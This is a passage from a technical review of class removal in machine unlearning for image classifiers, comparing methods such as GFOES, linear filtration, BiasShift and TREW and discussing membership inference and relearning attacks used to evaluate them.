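The projection removes everything in the layer that varied along d, which may include information needed to recognize other classes. Suppose a ship has activation (0, 1) and the ship class has weight vector (0, 10). Before the projection, the ship scores 10 for ship and 8 for truck. The projection changes the ship weight vector to (4.8, 6.4), which lowers the ship score to 6.4, below the truck score of 8. Adding the ship direction to the retain directions would protect ships, but the truck and ship directions together span the whole plane, so the projection would remove nothing and the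 model would still recognize automobiles.

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, so they are more likely to have a direction that only automobiles use. The conflict is milder there but remains, and Kodge and colleagues handle it with two scaling factors that set how strongly the weaker forget and retain directions count. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, they report that accuracy fell below 1% on the removed class and dropped by about 1.5% on the others.

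### Working without the original images

Most of these methods need images that an operator may no longer have. DELETE doesn't need the retain set, but it does need the photographs that the person wants deleted. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that all earlier methods needed some original data, whether the retain set, the forget set or both.

Song, Yang and colleagues, in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, published in 2026, argue that an operator should delete the person's images first and unlearn afterwards. Their method, GFOES, uses no forget images and as little as 5% of the training images of each retain class. Like UNSIR, it trains on artificial images under the forget label, but a second network generates them:

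1. The generator turns random noise into images with the label "automobile". The program measures the original model's loss on them, L_max, which should be high.
2. The program fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on these images and the retain sample for one pass, then measures the copy's loss on the retain sample, L_min. This should stay low.
3. It adjusts the generator to reduce λ/L_max + (1 − λ)L_min, and adjusts λ as it goes.
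4. It fine-tunes the real classifier on the generated images and the retain sample at a high learning rate, which removes the class.
5. It fine-tunes on the retain sample alone at a lower rate, which restores the other classes.

The reciprocal in step 3 prevents the runaway of gradient ascent. Once L_max is large, increasing it further hardly reduces 1/L_max.

With 5% of the retain images, GFOES reduced forget accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept a retain accuracy of 86.35%, compared with 90.23% in the original model. UNSIR also reduced forget accuracy to zero and kept a retain accuracy of 84.00%. GKT, a distillation method that uses no original images, kept only 55.23%. Retraining on the same 5% gave 47.21%, so starting from the original model helps a lot when so few images are available.

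GFOES took 620 seconds on CIFAR-10, about 6% of the time for retraining, and spent nearly all of it on the generator. UNSIR took 27 seconds, and GKT took longer than retraining. GFOES had 2.35 points higher retain accuracy than UNSIR but took 23 times as long. Song and colleagues justify the extra time by noting that the forgotten images still formed a cluster in the model's features after UNSIR.

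Their comparisons with other methods deserve less weight. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn all need the forget set, but Song and colleagues gave them random noise instead. They also list the same forget accuracies for gradient ascent on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, to two decimal places in all six settings, which looks like a copying error.

An operator can avoid the data problem by preparing the model for class removal during training. *NOVO* (2025) does this with a vision transformer. In each batch, the program randomly splits the classes into a mock forget set and a retain set, and trains the network to fail on the mock forget set. The operator can later remove a class by withdrawing its "keys", without any fine-tuning.

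### Data, time and settings compared

Run times are hard to compare across papers because the hardware and the number of passes over the data differ. Song and colleagues measured the GFOES time below. The other times are estimates for removing one CIFAR-10 class, based on the number of images each method processes. They assume 20 passes for unlearning and 150 for retraining, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, count a teacher's forward pass as a third of a training step, and exclude the search for settings.

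| Method | Images needed | Time relative to retraining | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | Forget and retain | About 20% | 3: learning rate, passes, share of retain set |
| SCRUB | Forget and retain | About 20% | 5: α, γ, learning rate, forget passes, retain passes |
| DELETE | Forget only | About 2% | 2: learning rate, passes |
| SalUn | Forget and retain | About 15% | 4: mask threshold, retain weight, learning rate, passes |
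| SSD | Forget and retain | About 1% | 2: α, λ |
| Sparsity penalty | Retain only | About 13% | 3: γ, learning rate, passes |
| Singular-value method | A few of each | Under 1% | 2: the two scaling factors |
| GFOES | 5–20% of retain | 6% | At least 5: two learning rates, two phase lengths, generator training |

SSD can also use stored importances, so an operator who computed F_D before deleting the training data would later need only the forget set.

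### Choosing the settings

Published results for the same method disagree, and different settings are a likely reason. Kurmanji and colleagues wrote that Bad Teacher was the fastest method in their tests but failed at forgetting and damaged accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it came within 0.3 percentage points of retraining on both forget and retain accuracy. They had searched between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻² for the best learning rate for each training-based method. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* used fixed settings for SCRUB and SalUn, and both preserved the retain classes less well than fine-tuning and random labels did. Its tests were also harder because they removed 30% or 50% of the classes.

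A learning rate that works for one request may not work for the next. When Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and varied the number of classes to remove, every method except DELETE lost accuracy on the retain classes or forgot less. They ran this comparison to support DELETE, their own method, but the result is consistent with how the gradients behave. A larger forget set means more updates per pass, and if the loss has no lower bound, the extra updates do more damage.

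Researchers often use the retrained model to choose settings. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, each search for settings minimised the gaps between the unlearned and retrained models in accuracy on the retain, forget and validation sets, plus a term for the success of a membership inference attack. This is fair for comparing methods at their best, but it does not show what an operator without a retrained model would achieve.

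The dependence on a retrained model can also be less visible. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes smaller steps in layers whose weights look unstable. They state that its stopping rule does not need the retrained model, but in their experiments a run could also stop once its outputs on the forget set were close enough to the retrained model's.

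Some methods do not need a retrained model as a reference. SCRUB+R takes its reference error from held-out images. Chundawat and colleagues propose a score, zero retrain forgetting, which compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with those of an untrained network and is highest when they match. Bad Teacher trains the model to produce this match, so the score favours it, and a retrained model that confidently labels automobiles as trucks would score lower. Some settings also do not need careful tuning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains a new teacher on a small support set, and its results hardly changed whether the teacher stopped at 30% or 99% training accuracy.

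Tuning is easier when removing a whole class than when removing scattered images, because the operator knows in advance that forget accuracy should be zero and retain accuracy should stay near its original level. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, that original level was 0.11 points from the retrained model's retain accuracy. The operator can check both accuracies on held-out images without retraining. Many settings may pass, though, and the operator would need a retrained model to tell which of them gives the right probabilities for the remaining classes. Measuring forget accuracy also requires images of the forget class, so an operator who has already deleted a person's photographs, as GFOES assumes, has to rely on settings that worked for other people.

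## The view that blocking the label at the output is enough

The simplest way to remove a class is to leave the body of the network as it is and stop the model from giving the label. The argument for this is that someone who sends a photograph to an online classifier gets back a label, perhaps with probabilities, but never the weights. If the model can no longer output "automobile" and its other outputs look like a retrained model's, the user can't tell that the operator never retrained it. Weak unlearning aims only for this similarity in outputs.

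*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, makes the same case more generally. Thorough removal often means changing all the parameters, which is difficult in a large model and may make it less useful. It is also hard to guarantee that the removal is complete. The survey therefore describes suppression as "a more pragmatic alternative".

### Cutting out the output unit

To cut out the automobile unit, the operator deletes its row of the head, which holds the class's weight vector and bias. The other nine logits stay the same, and the softmax now shares the probability among them. Each remaining class k gets

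p′_k = p_k / (1 − p_auto)

These are the probabilities that DELETE trains a network to produce, but cutting gives them at once.

Blocking the label reduces forget accuracy to zero because the model can no longer predict that class. Retain accuracy cannot fall because the only predictions that change on retained images were already wrong. If the blocked class is automobile, a truck that was misclassified as an automobile now gets the class with the next-highest score, which may be right.

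Baumhauer and colleagues expect an automobile's remaining logits to be unnaturally low, because the original network learned to give automobiles one high logit, and cutting removes it. A retrained network would more likely give an automobile a fairly high logit for some other class, such as "truck".

### Linear filtration

Baumhauer and colleagues designed linear filtration to correct this. It passes the logits through a matrix, as follows, with the k classes numbered from 0 and class 0 as the forget class:

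1. The operator runs some images of each class through the network and averages their logits. The average for class j is a vector a_j with k entries, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix A.
2. The operator sets a target for each average, with only k − 1 entries. For a retained class, the target is π(a_j), the old average without its entry for class 0. For the forget class, it is a vector z that the operator chooses. The targets form the columns of a matrix B.
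3. The filter matrix is F = BA⁻¹, which turns each old average into its target. This requires A to be invertible.
4. If W is the weight matrix of the old head, the new head is FW. Any biases go through F in the same way.

The new head absorbs the filter, so the operator can delete W, and then nobody can restore the old outputs just by removing the filter. The method needs little computation, most of it in step 1. With only ten images per class, the CIFAR-10 results were almost as good as with the full test set.

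The method depends on the choice of z. Setting z = π(a_0) is the same as cutting out the unit. The version that Baumhauer and colleagues recommend, *normalisation*, shifts all the entries of π(a_0) by the same amount:

z = π(a_0) − m_0 + m

Here m_0 is the mean of the entries of π(a_0), and m is the mean of all the entries in the retained classes' targets. The idea is that the differences between the entries of π(a_0) already show which classes the forget class resembles, so only the entries' overall level needs correcting.

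Suppose a classifier has three classes, with these mean logits in the order automobile, truck, frog:

- Automobile images: (6, 2, −2)
- Truck images: (1, 7, 1)
- Frog images: (−1, 1, 7)

Without the automobile entry, the averages are (2, −2), (7, 1) and (1, 7). The first has a mean of 0 and the other two have a mean of 4, so normalisation adds 4 to both entries of the first and gives z = (6, 2). The filter matrix is

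| | Old automobile logit | Old truck logit | Old frog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New truck logit | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| New frog logit | 0.75 | −0.125 | 1.125 |

For the average automobile, the new truck logit is 0.75 · 6 + 0.875 · 2 − 0.125 · 2 = 6, and the new frog logit is 2. The average logits remain (7, 1) for trucks and (1, 7) for frogs. The model now gives an average automobile logits similar to a truck's, though it is slightly less sure of the truck label.

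Compared with cutting, this filter adds the same number to both remaining logits: 0.75 times the old automobile logit, minus 0.125 times the truck logit, plus 0.125 times the frog logit. The number varies from image to image, but the softmax cancels it, so (2, −2) and (6, 2) both give "truck" a probability of 98.2%. The same is true with any number of classes, because normalisation changes only the forget-class column of B and changes every entry in it equally. Normalisation therefore gives the same labels and probabilities as cutting, and the difference matters only if someone can see the raw logits.

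### Telling filtered models from retrained ones

Baumhauer and colleagues tested filtration with 100 networks trained on all the data and 100 trained without the forget class. They filtered the first group and recorded every network's logits on the test images. They then trained an attacking classifier to predict, from the logits for one image, which group the network came from. They used 70 networks from each group to train the attacker and the other 30 to test it.

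They report the attacker's *advantage*, which is 2 · (accuracy − ½). It is zero for guessing and one for an attacker that is always right. These are the results on forget-class images for a nearest-neighbour attacker, which compares each set of logits with those it has stored:

| Forget class | Cutting | Normalisation | New head on old features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: airplane | 0.609 | 0.146 | 0.951 |
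| MNIST: digit zero | 0.593 | 0.327 | 0.462 |
| AT&T faces: 4 of 40 people | 0.467 | 0.381 | 0.985 |

On CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced the attacker's accuracy from 80% to 57%. With either method, the networks correctly labelled 69.2% of the remaining classes' test images, the same as after retraining.

Normalisation helped much less on the faces, which are closest to the case of a person withdrawing consent. The nearest-neighbour attacker was still right 69% of the time, and an AdaBoost attacker 73%. When Baumhauer and colleagues kept the features and trained a new head on the retain set (last column), the attacker could almost always identify the network on CIFAR-10 and the faces. It did equally well on images of the remaining classes, so it was probably detecting a general change in the logits rather than a trace of the forget class.

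Normalisation changes only the overall level of the logits, so on CIFAR-10 that level seems to have been most of what distinguished cut networks from retrained ones. An online service that returns only probabilities doesn't reveal this level, so plain cutting should do about as well there. The average probabilities for airplanes also matched those of the retrained networks well. These networks were small, however. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained ResNet-18 models assign more probability to similar classes than simple rescaling predicts.

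The attacker in this experiment also saw only one image at a time. A real attacker could send many airplane photographs to the same model and combine the answers. If the answers were independent, a majority vote over 101 photographs would raise 57% accuracy to about 93%. Answers from one model are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but 57% probably understates the risk.

Baumhauer and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no earlier outputs for images of the deleted class. Earlier outputs for any image would expose the shortcut, because cutting and normalisation preserve the ratio between any two remaining probabilities. If the old model assigned "truck" exactly 50 times the probability of "frog" for some photograph, the new one will too. Retraining would almost certainly change that ratio.

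### A filter that leaves the model alone

*MPRU* (Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues, 2025) filters the model's output probabilities and leaves even the head unchanged. The filter can therefore also be used with classifiers that are not neural networks, such as those built from decision trees.

The filter mixes two sets of probabilities. One is the rescaled set that cutting would give. The other is a fixed pattern for the forget class, which is meant to reflect how the model divides the remaining probability when it sees an automobile. The pattern gets more weight when the model is more confident that the image shows an automobile, up to about half. (The published formula for the pattern projects the average automobile output onto a plane perpendicular to itself. This gives a vector of zeros, so the program presumably calculates something else.)

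After Peng and colleagues used a filter to remove "automobile" from a ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining classes was 93.11%, compared with 92.77% before removal and 92.52% after retraining. On automobile images, the average divergence from the retrained model's outputs was 0.95 nats for the filtered model and 14.37 for the original. Two retrained networks would also differ somewhat, but Peng and colleagues do not report by how much, so it is hard to judge whether 0.95 is small. The filter took 9 milliseconds on average for CIFAR-10, evidently not counting the time to run the images through the network, while retraining took 201 seconds.

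### BiasShift: changing one number

Zheng and colleagues show that an operator can get nearly the same effect as cutting by changing a single number. Their BiasShift subtracts a constant β from the forget class's bias:

b_auto ← b_auto − β

With β = 15, the odds of "automobile" against any other class fall by a factor of e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) for every image. For an image of an automobile, odds of 49 to 1 become about 1 to 67,000.

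When Zheng and colleagues did this to one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18, forget accuracy fell from 93.20% to zero. Retain accuracy rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the model stopped mistaking other images for the forgotten class. The change took 0.018 seconds. Forget accuracy also fell to zero on CIFAR-100 (β = 25) and Tiny-ImageNet (β = 10), and retain accuracy rose slightly.

Researchers mostly judge class removal by forget accuracy, retain accuracy and time. Zheng and colleagues offer BiasShift as a warning about these scores, not as a method to use. In the CIFAR-10 test, none of the fine-tuning, relabelling, distillation or weight-selection methods they compared beat BiasShift on any of the three, yet BiasShift leaves the features and all the weight vectors unchanged. Good scores therefore can't show that a method has changed anything beyond the last layer.

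### The trace in the biases

Anyone who can read the head after BiasShift can see which class the operator removed, because its bias is far below the others. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a score based on the gap between the forgotten class's bias and the average of the others. The table converts their CIFAR-10 scores back into gaps:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Bias gap | Time |
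|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.20% | 95.53% | 0.03 | – |
| Retraining | 0% | 95.67% | 0.16 | 1,972 s |
| BiasShift | 0% | 96.14% | 14.97 | 0.018 s |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 93.93% | 0.07 | 204 s |
| SCRUB | 0% | 95.66% | 0.64 | 314 s |
| TS-BGRM | 0% | 96.70% | 0.03 | 11 s |
| LB-HR | 0% | 95.89% | 0.03 | 40 s |

Retraining also lowers the forgotten class's bias if the operator keeps the old ten-output head, but by much less. In the retrained network, that bias ended up 0.14 below the lowest of the other nine. A low bias is therefore evidence of a shortcut only when the gap is much larger, such as 15.

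The last two rows of the table show Zheng and colleagues' remedies. Both keep the features fixed and train only the head. They are designed to make the model forget through the weight vectors instead of an extreme bias.

TS-BGRM (two-stage bias gradient reversal mechanism) starts by training briefly on the forget set with the correct labels. Normally this would raise the forgotten class's bias and lower the others, but TS-BGRM reverses the gradient for that bias, so all ten biases tend to fall together and no large gap opens. It then trains the head on the retain set to restore accuracy. A version without the reversal also reached zero forget accuracy but had a bias gap of 0.16, so the reversal evidently helps to hide the trace rather than to remove the class.

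LB-HR (lower-bound hinge regularization) trains the head on the retain set and adds a penalty if the bias falls below a chosen limit:

L = (cross-entropy on D_r) + λ · max(0, b_min − b_auto)²

The penalty is zero while the bias is above b_min. Below that, it pulls the bias back up, more strongly the further the bias has fallen.

Both remedies leave a smaller gap than retraining does. This helps hide which class the operator removed, but it overcorrects if the aim is to resemble a retrained model with ten outputs, whose bias for the forgotten class should be somewhat low. An operator who doesn't need the tenth output can avoid the question by deleting the whole row, as in cutting.

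### What someone with the weights can recover

The main objection to blocking the label is that the rest of the network still contains what it learned from the images it was supposed to forget. Anyone who has the weights can use that information, including the operator, a company that buys the model, and a thief.

BiasShift is the easiest to undo, by adding the 15 back. Even a deleted row may be recoverable. For each training image, the gradients on the ten logits add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the ten weight vectors. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, gradually brings that sum close to zero. The deleted automobile vector is then roughly the negative of the sum of the other nine, so anyone with the cut head can calculate it. (In such a network the logits of every image also add up to nearly zero, which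 makes A hard to invert and linear filtration unreliable.)

Normalisation doesn't discard the forgotten class's weights either. In the three-class example, each row of the new head contains 0.75 times the old automobile vector.

If the old row is lost, an attacker can build a new one from the features. The relearning attack in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* calculates a new weight vector and bias from the average features of a few images of the forgotten class.

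*Source-Free Class Relearning* shows that an attacker may not need any images. The attack, SFRA, generates random feature vectors and runs them through the head. It keeps the head's labels for the most confidently classified vectors, relabels the least confident ones as the forgotten class, and trains only the head on the result. On CIFAR-10, it raised average forget accuracy from zero to 95.19% in models that DELETE had unlearned, while retain accuracy fell from 94.97% to 90.82%. In retrained models, forget accuracy rose to only 32.72%, so much of what the attack recovered from the DELETE models probably came from their earlier training on the class. The experiments did not include cutting or BiasShift, but neither method changes the features that the forgotten images helped to shape, so there is little reason to expect them to resist the attack better.

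Peng and colleagues treat some of this remaining influence as an advantage. Their filtered model was often slightly more accurate on the retain classes than the retrained one, and they suggest this is because it could still use what it had learned from the forgotten images. An operator who only wants to retire a label may welcome this, but someone who withdrew their photographs would expect the model to stop benefiting from them.

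Baumhauer and colleagues accept most of this objection. They call their approach limited because it is shallow, and they say that rigorous security guarantees should assume an attacker who knows the weights. They defend the weaker assumption, that an attacker sees only logits, as closer to practice. But their method protects the person only while the operator keeps the weights private and doesn't use them to recover the class, which is why they require the operator to act in good faith. They leave it to legal scholars to decide whether the method satisfies the right to be forgotten.

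## Does zero accuracy on the class show that the model behaves as if retrained?

Zero accuracy on the class does not show that the model behaves as if retrained, because BiasShift achieves it by changing a single number in the last layer. Zero accuracy shows only that "automobile" is never the network's top label for an automobile image. A retrained network also gives these images particular wrong labels with particular probabilities, and an unlearned network can score zero while matching neither the labels nor the probabilities.

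### What the usual scores can hide

The forget accuracy depends only on the model's top label for each image. A network that gives an SUV a 49% probability of being an automobile and a 51% probability of being a truck gets the same score on that image as one that gives "automobile" a probability of one in a million.

Retain accuracy is an average, so it can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single class. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed "willow tree" from a CIFAR-100 network with one of their own methods, accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%. With 99 classes left, that drop lowers the average by about 0.26 percentage points. They suggest that the classes that lost the most accuracy look like willows. This is plausible for maples but less so for lions and otters, which lost seven points each.

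Run time measures cost and is no evidence of forgetting.

Other scores compare the unlearned network's outputs with a retrained network's. Andreou and colleagues define several of these. *Completeness* is the share of images to which both networks give the same label, whether or not it is right. Activation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence compare the full sets of probabilities. An early version of the paper by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proposed a score based on the total variation distance, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

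TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

The distance between two sets of class probabilities is zero if they are identical and one if no class has a nonzero probability in both. Suppose a retrained network gives an image of an automobile probabilities of 0.90 for truck and 0.10 for ship, while an unlearned network gives it 0.70 for truck, 0.10 for ship and 0.20 for frog. The distance is 0.20, because that much probability would have to move from frog to truck to make the two sets equal.

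Computing any of these distances requires a retrained network. As with the filter of Peng and colleagues, the results are hard to interpret without the distance between two retrained networks for comparison.

Comparing the weights directly is less useful. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for instance if they have the same neurons in a different order. In the face experiments by Andreou and colleagues, the weight distance from the retrained ResNet-18 was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six methods, although their average forget accuracies ranged from zero to 89%.

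### Why too little confidence is also a trace

Gradient ascent and BiasShift can both overshoot, pushing the probability of "automobile" far below the range that retrained networks give. A probability that low is evidence that someone altered the network.

Suppose retrained networks with a tenth output give a photograph odds of about 1 to 400 for "automobile". The logarithm of those odds is about −6. Assume it varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1. BiasShift can lower it to about −11, five standard deviations below the retrained value. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about one retrained network in 3.5 million would go that low. Forget accuracy is zero for both the retrained networks and the BiasShift network, but anyone who can see the probabilities and has a few retrained networks for comparison can tell that the BiasShift network was altered and which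 class the operator removed.

Deleting the tenth output removes this clue, so the observer then has to look at how the network divides probability among the other nine classes.

### Membership inference for a whole class

After a whole class is removed, an attacker may use membership inference to try to learn whether a particular photograph of an automobile was in the training set, or whether the network ever trained on automobiles.

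When the attack tests whether a particular photograph was used in training, the members are the 5,000 automobile training images, and the right control is the 1,000 automobile test images. If the evaluator used test images of all ten classes instead, the attack could succeed just by recognising automobiles. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) gives this reason for using the same mix of classes in the forget set and the control images.

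A network can pass this comparison without forgetting anything. If it labels 93% of the training automobiles and 93% of the test automobiles correctly, with similar confidence, the attack finds no difference between the two sets. To find out whether the network ever trained on the class, the evaluator has to compare it with networks trained without that class.

Many papers on class removal use a simpler test, which *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes. The evaluator trains an attack classifier to tell retained training images (members) from test images (non-members) using the network's confidence, then applies it to the forget set. The score, *MIA efficacy*, is the share of forget images that the attack classifier labels as non-members. A high value is good because a retrained network has never seen these images.

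Other papers report the attack's success, so for them a low value is good. The same word, "MIA", may stand for any of these:

| Score | What it measures | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| MIA efficacy | Share of forget images that the attack calls non-members | High, usually 100% |
| MIA difference (Andreou and colleagues) | Share of forget images that the attack calls members, minus the same share for a retrained network | 0 |
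| Attack accuracy | How often the attack tells forgotten from unseen, or unlearned from retrained | 50% |
| Advantage (Baumhauer and colleagues) | 2 · (attack accuracy − ½) | 0 |
| Indiscernibility (Cadet and colleagues) | 1 − \|2 · attack accuracy − 1\| | 1 |

The indiscernibility score of Cadet and colleagues gives attack accuracies of 40% and 60% the same penalty. This makes sense because an attacker who is wrong more often than chance can reverse every answer.

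Authors disagree about whether the usual test, a membership inference attack (MIA), is worth running on a removed class. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) argues for the test in general, because successful unlearning should erase any sign of membership. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) relies on it for classes, and takes its method's MIA efficacy of 0.99 on CIFAR-100 as evidence that the information about the forget set is gone.

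*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023), by contrast, states that its class-removal methods are not designed to resist traditional membership attacks. It tries a class-level attack instead. The experimenters kept one of ten classes out of training, then unlearned a second class until its loss was similar to that of the held-out class. The attack then tried to distinguish the two classes by their loss. This comes closer to testing whether the network ever trained on the unlearned class, but the control is weak because two classes, such as automobiles and frogs, may well have different losses in a network that trained on neither.

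The objection to the usual test is sound when the attack relies on the probability of the correct label, as the confidence-based attack in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) does. Once a network gives "automobile" almost no probability, such an attack will classify nearly every automobile as a non-member, regardless of what the rest of the network contains. BiasShift should therefore pass easily. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the original ResNet-18 had an MIA efficacy of 0.02%, and all eleven earlier unlearning methods scored between 85% and 100%. For a removed class, the score adds little information beyond forget accuracy.

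### Attacks fitted to each example

Hayes and colleagues describe a proper test as a game. One party trains a network, picks some examples and unlearns them. A fair coin flip then decides whether an attacker receives a forgotten example or one that was never in the training data. The attacker knows the data distribution, the training algorithm and the unlearning algorithm, and wins by correctly saying which kind of example it received. If unlearned and retrained networks had the same distribution, no attacker could do better than guessing.

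Most papers on unlearning use what Hayes and colleagues call a *population attack*, which applies one rule to every example. This works poorly because images differ in difficulty. A plain side view of a truck may get a probability of 0.99 from a network that never trained on it, while an unusual view might get 0.40 from a network that never trained on it and 0.80 from one that unlearned it imperfectly. A single threshold of 0.9 would wrongly classify the first image as a member and the second, imperfectly unlearned image as a non-member.

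U-LiRA, the unlearning likelihood ratio attack, makes a separate decision for each example:

1. The attacker trains a number of *shadow models*, networks that imitate the one under attack. Some train on the example and then unlearn it, while others never see it.
2. The attacker records the output that each shadow model gives for the example and estimates two distributions, one for "forgotten" and one for "unseen".
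3. The attacker runs the example through the real network and calculates how likely the output is under each distribution. The more likely one is the guess.

The attack needs many extra networks, so Cadet and colleagues run it only on methods that have already passed a population attack. A related attack, RMIA, takes less computation. It compares an example with random examples from the same population, pair by pair, and combines the likelihood ratios. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that it beat earlier attacks even with very few extra networks.

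Hayes and colleagues ran per-example attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on the language model PaLM 2, and found that population attacks had substantially overstated the privacy that unlearning provides. Only some forgotten examples were well protected, and some methods made certain examples easier to identify than before unlearning. Stopping the unlearning at a different point for each example did not solve this. With two leading methods, more than half of the retained training examples also leaked more information after unlearning, so removing one person from a face recognition system could expose others who had not asked to be removed.

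Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, give another reason a failed attack can mislead. The evaluator trains the attack to tell members from non-members, then applies it to forgotten examples, which may resemble neither. The bound they prove on the attack's error has an extra term that grows with this mismatch, which the evaluator cannot observe directly.

Their experiments show how inaccurate membership inference attacks can be, even on a retrained network. They retrained a ResNet-18 without a random 5% of CIFAR-10, so all the removed images were non-members. An attack based on likelihood ratios correctly classified 87.84% of them as non-members, and RMIA only 66.68%. For a vision transformer on another dataset, RMIA's figure was 15.33%. An evaluator who used that figure to judge unlearning would conclude that retraining had failed. These tests removed random images rather than a whole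 class, but they give a good reason to report an attack's result on retrained networks next to its result on unlearned ones.

### Where the automobiles go

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed an attack specifically for removed classes. It uses the fact that retrained networks mostly take automobiles for trucks. They call it the Class Membership Inference Attack, or CMIA, a name that *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* had used for its own, different attack. It works as follows:

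1. The evaluator trains a few networks without automobiles, usually three.
2. For each retained class, such as truck, the evaluator collects the truck logits that one of these networks gives to test images. A simple classifier learns to tell trucks from the other retained classes by this one number.
3. The evaluator gives the classifier the truck logits of automobile test images and records how many it accepts as trucks. The class that accepts the most automobiles is the nearest class.
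4. The evaluator trains the same kind of classifier on the unlearned network's truck logits and compares the share of automobiles that it accepts.

In the version that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues published at ICML in 2026, retrained ResNet-18 networks classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. The share was 76.7% after fine-tuning, 52.2% after the singular-value method of Kodge and colleagues, 35.2% after random labeling and 6.5% after SalUn. The low figures for random labeling and SalUn make sense because both methods train the network to spread automobiles over all the remaining classes.

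Anyone who knows that retrained networks score about 90% can tell from a score of 6.5% that the network was trained on automobiles. The attack also works without the original training data. In a second experiment, the attacker had only a separate half of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a single network on that half with the automobiles removed. Retraining scored 83.1%, fine-tuning 66.8% and SalUn 2.1%.

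An early version of the paper, from 2025, used a scale where lower scores meant closer to retraining. Retraining scored 0.001, fine-tuning 0.221, SalUn 0.768 and the singular-value method 0.944. Fine-tuning came closest to retraining in both versions, but SalUn and the singular-value method were in the opposite order. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the finding that many unlearned networks fail to treat automobiles like trucks.

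### Reweighting the remaining probabilities

The early version proposed a remedy called RWFT, which fine-tunes the network on each forget image towards the same rescaled probabilities as cutting out the automobile unit, p̃_k = p_k / (1 − p_auto). Suppose the original network gives an image 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, 0.02 for ship and 0.01 for airplane. Dividing the last three by their sum, 0.10, gives 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for ship and 0.10 for airplane. The program trains the network on these targets for the forget set and on the correct labels for the retain set.

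On the early version's attack, a variant that changed only two layers scored 0.031, close to the retrained model's score, while the variant that changed the whole network scored 0.514, worse than plain fine-tuning.

According to the 2026 version, these targets fall short because a network that never learned to tell automobiles from trucks gives "truck" a larger share than rescaling does. With plain reweighting, only 47.2% of automobiles were classified as trucks. These tests did not include DELETE, but it trains towards the same target, so there is reason to doubt that it matches retraining either.

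The newer method, TREW (tilted reweighting), shifts the target towards similar classes:

q_k = p̃_k · exp(β s_k) / Σ_j p̃_j · exp(β s_j)

Here s_k measures how similar class k is to the forgotten class, based on the angle between their weight vectors in the last layer, and β sets the strength of the shift. For automobiles, the most similar class by this measure is truck, followed by ship and airplane. At the recommended β = 10, the shift is modest. If the nine remaining classes started with equal shares, truck's share would rise from 0.11 to 0.15. In the example above, the target for "truck" would rise from 0.70 to about 0.77 if the other classes were all equally similar to automobiles.

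Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed automobiles with different values of β:

| β | Retain accuracy | Automobiles that pass for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain reweighting) | 94.35% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 94.37% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 94.28% | 82.1% |
| 15 | 93.78% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 77.67% | 98.6% |
| Retraining | 94.58% | 90.1% |

The result at β = 20, which the paper describes as even stronger protection, is 98.6%. That is about as far above the retrained networks' 90.1% as the 82.1% at β = 10 is below it. An attacker could detect either difference, so a higher value is better only up to the retrained value.

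TREW scores well on this attack partly because its target favours the class that the attack examines. U-LiRA, a more independent check, distinguished TREW networks from retrained ones 71% of the time, where 50% would be ideal, although it used only three shadow models of each kind.

Some of the published figures also need checking. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 version reports a retain accuracy of 94.28 ± 0.47% and an MIA efficacy of 97.65 ± 2.06% for TREW. The early version reported the same four numbers for RWFT. Two methods with different targets should not agree to two decimal places, so at least one version probably reports the other method's results.

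### How rankings change with the score, the class and the seed

The same paper compares many methods on several scores at once. These are its results for removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average share of forgotten images that pass for the nearest class:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MIA efficacy | U-LiRA accuracy | Nearest-class score |
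|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 94.83% | 100% | 50% (ideal) | 95.27% |
| TREW | 0% | 94.28% | 97.65% | 71.12% | 95.82% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 85.60% | 96.53% | 72.57% | 84.78% |
| Singular-value method | 0% | 94.17% | 97.20% | 79.30% | 67.19% |
| Random labels | 0% | 84.74% | 94.99% | 96.79% | 49.21% |
| Gradient ascent | 14.12% | 90.25% | 96.70% | 84.47% | 28.15% |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.9% | 93.21% | 100% | 98.32% | 14.19% |
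| SCRUB | 0% | 91.07% | 85.01% | 71.91% | 10.24% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.11% | 96.33% | 97.50% | 9.62% |

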